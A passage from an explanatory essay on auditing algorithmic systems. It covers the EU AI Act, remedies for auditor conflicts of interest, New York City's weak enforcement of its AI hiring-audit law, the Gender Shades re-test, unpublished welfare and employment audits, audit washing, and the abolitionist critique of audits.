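The EU's AI Act often requires no outside auditor. Developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, may assess their own compliance. Biometric systems need an outside assessment if the developer hasn't fully applied the official standards, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices often needs one too. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and those for the other high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

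### Which remedies fit which problem?

Accreditation is the most familiar remedy. An accreditation body examines an auditing firm's staff, methods and safeguards against bias, and can withdraw its approval. This would help with incompetence, a serious problem in a field that almost anyone can enter. It would do much less about the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. The regulator in Gujarat already certified its auditors, and they still failed to report most violations. Strict requirements also raise costs, which could drive out all but a few large auditing firms and make audits too expensive for small developers.

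Having a public body assign the auditor is the option with the best evidence behind it. New York City could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each employer and recalculate a sample of the results. This should work well for bias audits because the calculation is the same each time and many firms can do it. Random assignment is harder for advanced AI models because few teams have the skills to assess them, and the draw might send a cybersecurity specialist to judge biological risks. An agency could instead pick from a short list of suitable teams, as long as the developer had no say in the choice.

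Pooled funding complements assignment. Each company pays into a fund, and the fund pays the auditor regardless of the findings. Under the DSA, the Commission already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee towards the cost of supervision, so it could collect this money without a new mechanism. The fund needn't be large. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that its most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so two audits a year for each of ten developers would cost $6 million to $12 million a year. But a fund alone would achieve little if companies could still pick their auditors. The European think tank interface proposes public grants and competitions to increase the supply of assessors, which would also help groups that refuse money from developers.

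Liability penalises auditors for false reports. In the earlier example, an unfavourable report cost the auditor $40,000 in future profit. If a regulator rechecked one audit in ten and caught every false one it checked, the penalty would have to exceed $400,000 to outweigh that loss. If auditors were assigned at random, an unfavourable report would not reduce their future profit, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. Heavy liability may also make auditors say less. Albert suspects that auditors withheld conclusions under the DSA because they feared contradicting the Commission and facing legal consequences. Penalties therefore suit false statements of fact, such as reporting a test that never took place, better than honest judgements that turn out to be wrong.

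Public auditors don't risk losing a client over a critical report, and they can have legal powers that private firms lack. A recommendation from interface is that European governments consider building or expanding their own evaluation bodies, with the British and French AI security institutes as models. Such bodies need to pay enough to attract people from AI companies, and they need a budget that a minister can't cut after an unwelcome report. They also have a conflict of interest when they audit their own government, as in Amsterdam, where the city ran both the welfare algorithm and most of the tests on it. An audit office that answers to the legislature would be a better choice for auditing such systems than the department that bought the software.

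## What happens after an audit?

An audit may lead to no changes, even when the auditor has no conflict of interest. If a hiring tool selects women at half the rate of men, New York City's Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that ratio but not to correct the disparity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms this in its FAQ and adds that employers must still follow anti-discrimination laws.

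### Five steps from a finding to a change

For an audit finding to lead to a change, someone has to publish it, and others have to be able to understand it. The organisation then needs a duty or an incentive to respond, and a deadline. Someone also has to check afterwards whether the problem has been fixed. Local Law 144 meets only some of these conditions.

| Step | What the law provides | Where it can fail |
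|---|---|---|
| Publication | The employer must post a summary of the audit | The employer may decide that the law doesn't cover its tool |
| A capable reader | Applicants can read the summary, and the city can inspect it | Few applicants know what an impact ratio is, and the city agency lacks expertise in AI |
| Duty or incentive | Fines for a missing audit, summary or notice | A bad ratio carries no fine under this law |
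| Deadline | A new audit every year | There is no date by which a disparity must shrink |
| Re-check | The next year's audit | The next audit may use different data |

Weaknesses at each step compound. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of findings would lead to a confirmed change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that skipped its audit for a year could owe $547,500. But if its chance of being caught were one in 1,000, the expected fine would be about $550, which is probably less than an audit costs. The law's effect therefore depends on how well the city looks for violations.

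### The Comptroller's test calls

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement system "ineffective".

The city agency had waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in those two years. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's line for questions and complaints, with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that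 was supposedly breaking the law.

Lost calls can explain at most part of the low number of complaints. If everyone complained by telephone and three-quarters of the calls were lost, two complaints received would mean that only about eight people had tried. Many applicants probably never knew that a tool had assessed them, or that they could complain about a missing audit.

In June 2025, before the Comptroller's findings came out, the agency's commissioner told the City Council that there had been few complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) also said that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue its "education-first approach". The agency later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but so few complaints were reaching it that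 it was badly placed to see any.

The agency had looked for violations itself only once, when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

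The 17 are potential violations, and some might disappear if investigators spoke to the employers. One company may also account for several. The sample left out the employers most likely to be breaking the law, those that used a hiring tool and published nothing. Timko and Schmidt explain that the agency took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. But both teams examined the same companies, so the gap between one problem and 17 is still good evidence that the agency's review was superficial.

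### What the agency promised, and what it did in 2026

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, train its staff, and keep a record of each complaint from arrival to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

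Citing limited resources, the agency declined to study why people so rarely complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. This left a large gap, because better handling of complaints won't expose an employer that nobody complains about. The companies behind the 17 potential violations also had little reason to expect a full investigation.

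The agency has since gained staff and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who came from the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the agency could now employ up to 561 people, the most ever. He listed recent successes, including $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay and a $1.5 million settlement with fast-food franchisees over workers' schedules. He didn't mention Local Law 144. He was describing the agency's achievements, so he had an obvious reason to include a case if there was one, though an omission from a budget speech doesn't prove that the agency was doing nothing.

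In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for safety. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that by October Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. This is evidence of more staff and firmer intentions, but not yet of employers changing their behaviour.

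The Comptroller's findings also reached the City Council. Hoodline reports that a bill introduced in May would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement actions.

A follow-up to a 2023 audit suggests how long it may take to act on an audit's recommendations. In the original audit, the Comptroller criticised the "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" of New York City agencies to governing their AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partially implemented the recommendations. It had written definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun to assess risks. It still had no complete list of the tools its agencies used and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies chose which tools to report,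 and some risk assessments were voluntary.

Those changes are real but modest for three years. The council has separately required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing further.

### The face recognition re-test

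The best-known case of an audit followed by improvement is *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017 they tested three companies' products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the companies when they published the results. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), using the same photographs and adding two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

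| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The products of all three named companies improved sharply within about a year, most of all for the group they had served worst. Both audits used the same photographs, so the improvement must have come from changes to the products. The two companies not included in the first study had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

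The comparison can't prove that the publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they might have been improving too. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 31% in both years, the case for publicity would be strong. If it had fallen from 50% to 31%, Amazon would have improved by about as many percentage points as Microsoft without being named. Five companies are also a small sample, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name.

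The named companies also knew that the researchers had used official portraits of politicians, so they could have improved their products more for those photographs than for, say, blurred images from a security camera. The study still most plausibly hastened the repairs, because the largest gains came where it had exposed the worst failures. It had several features that Local Law 144 lacks: a named product, a result that any customer could understand, and researchers who came back to check.

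### Which audits have consequences?

To study the consequences of audits across the whole field, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with reports and web pages from six other kinds of auditor. They then searched for documented results, such as a fine, a new policy or a change to the system.

| Auditor | Typical result | Example |
|---|---|---|
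| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits, changes to systems | The end of an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Civil society groups | Successful lawsuits, suspensions and bans | An injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
| Governments | Fines and standards | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok for misusing children's data |
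| Lawyers for affected people | Withdrawal of systems, disclosure of contracts | The reversal of a British algorithm that set pupils' A-level grades |
| Academics | Often unclear | The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset used to train models |
| Companies reporting on themselves | Changes of practice and promises of more | Commitments made after consulting outside groups |
| Consulting agencies | Mostly unclear or unstated | HireVue's changes to its hiring tools, after a formal complaint |

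Audits by journalists had the most impact. Academics often treated an audit as an intellectual exercise and rarely demanded specific changes. Only 14% of abstracts for academic audits of products, models or algorithms mentioned "accountability", compared with a third of abstracts for academic audits of the communities and institutions around a system.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits achieve more when they are specific. An auditor who names a company and says what it should do differently gives the company a demand to answer and campaigners something to press for. They found that the timing of an audit and the type of auditor mattered less than the audit's goal, target, design, communication and scope. Internal auditors get earlier access but may fail to persuade their managers, while external auditors can publish freely but are easy to ignore.

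These findings are better evidence of what successful audits have in common than of how often audits succeed. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations outside academia, such as ProPublica and The Markup, which investigates technology companies. Such organisations tend to have well-known successes. The study doesn't count their failed audits, so it can't give a success rate or show that failed audits were less specific. It also understates what consultants achieve, because much of their work is confidential.

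### How findings disappear

Confidentiality can also hide a failure to act. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings of an audit of a Latin American child welfare model. The audit began unusually well, because an international institution that had funded the system requested it and Eticas, the auditor, got broad access to the system's data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 with a long list of recommendations, such as telling caseworkers what the score really predicted and what share of cases the model missed.

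The institutions that commissioned the report never published it. Eticas doesn't know whether anyone adopted the recommendations, and it assumes the system is still scoring children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings in 2026, but their duty of confidentiality prevented them from naming the country. So parents there can't know that the findings concern their children, and local journalists can't easily ask the ministry about them.

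A second audit, of a national system that matches job seekers with vacancies, also remains unpublished. Eticas conducted it in 2020 and 2021, using records from a database of more than 25,000 job seekers. The auditors studied the system's fairness, whether its decisions could be explained, and who was accountable for them. Without the report, job seekers can't find out how the system treated them.

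Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication "converts an audit into accountability". They contrast these cases with the published audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, which they say informed both its deployer and a regional policy programme. But three audits are too few to establish a rule, and an audit can inform the organisation that uses a system without changing the system. They don't say whether Robot Laura now underestimates young women's risk less than it did before the audit.

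Their later work shows that goodwill isn't enough either. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed 13 AI systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with a German development agency. The project teams shared documents and often their code, and many of the recommended fixes were cheap, such as removing farmers' identities from the records used by a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields. But a team that made every recommended change got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better access to funding.

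Their main remedy is for funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding and to require publication in the contract, before a bad result can tempt anyone to suppress it. Some ministries might then refuse an audit or share less data. A contract could allow a few months for urgent repairs before publication, as long as the auditee couldn't extend the delay, and could keep personal data private. For a system that scores millions of children, the risk of losing some voluntary audits seems worth taking, because the public gains almost nothing from a secret audit.

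### Audit washing

A company can also publish a weak audit to make an inadequate system look sound, which critics call audit washing. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of some of its tools from ORCAA, O'Neil's firm, and set the scope itself. Birhane and colleagues recount that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis, and found the audit too general to support specific demands. After a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, HireVue said it would stop analysing applicants' faces. The complaint may have influenced that decision more than the audit did.

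Audit washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. An auditor may truthfully report that a tool selects men and women at similar rates, and the company may then advertise the tool as fair. Governments face a similar temptation, because a law requiring audits lets them say they have dealt with discrimination while employers carry on as before.

Some states have regulated hiring tools without requiring audits. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation in Illinois if the effect is discriminatory. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires employers to notify people about a tool instead of auditing it. The Illinois law addresses the harm directly, so an employer can't comply just by filing a document. But someone has to prove the effect, and a rejected applicant rarely has data about other applicants.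 A published audit could supply that evidence.

Connecticut also allows courts to consider an employer's tests for bias when deciding discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools even though the law doesn't require it. But employers could also cite a weak test in court, so the benefit will depend on whether judges ask how the test was done.

### Should the system exist at all?

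Abolitionists object more fundamentally that auditors usually take a system's purpose for granted and assess how well the system serves it. Everyone involved then ends up discussing error rates instead of whether the system should exist. A face recognition product that makes fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women is fairer by the measure in *Gender Shades*, but it may also be more useful to a police force that wants to track them.

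Auditors tend to recommend repairs. Eticas saw the child welfare system as a detector of poverty, yet the recommendations that Galdon Clavell and Magaard list would all have left it running. They describe evaluation as "not a brake on AI adoption" but a way to make systems work better. That may reassure a ministry nervous about commissioning an audit, but an abolitionist would see it as an admission that audits help keep these systems in use. Birhane and colleagues also warn that a very narrow audit can make it harder to argue for wider change.

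Courts, regulators and journalists need evidence before they can stop a system, and audits provide it. In 2022 a court ruled Buenos Aires's facial recognition system unconstitutional after technical examinations exposed thousands of unlawful searches. After journalists investigated Facebook's advertising, the US Department of Justice reached a settlement that required the company to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. Birhane and colleagues' list of successes includes several abolished systems, among them the liver algorithm.

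These cases show that audits can do more than improve systems that shouldn't exist, but not that an audit alone is enough to end one. In Buenos Aires, the lawsuit came first, and the court ordered the examinations. The auditors of the child welfare model also compiled a damning record, but no judge, regulator or journalist saw it. Nobody has measured how often audits distract people from asking whether to abolish a system and how often they help answer that question.

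Abolitionists are right that an audit can't decide whether a system's purpose is acceptable. Even a perfectly accurate system for finding welfare fraud would examine every applicant to catch a few. But test results may stop a system when an objection of principle has not. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare algorithm despite the Participation Council's objection, and stopped the pilot only after the city's own tests found bias.
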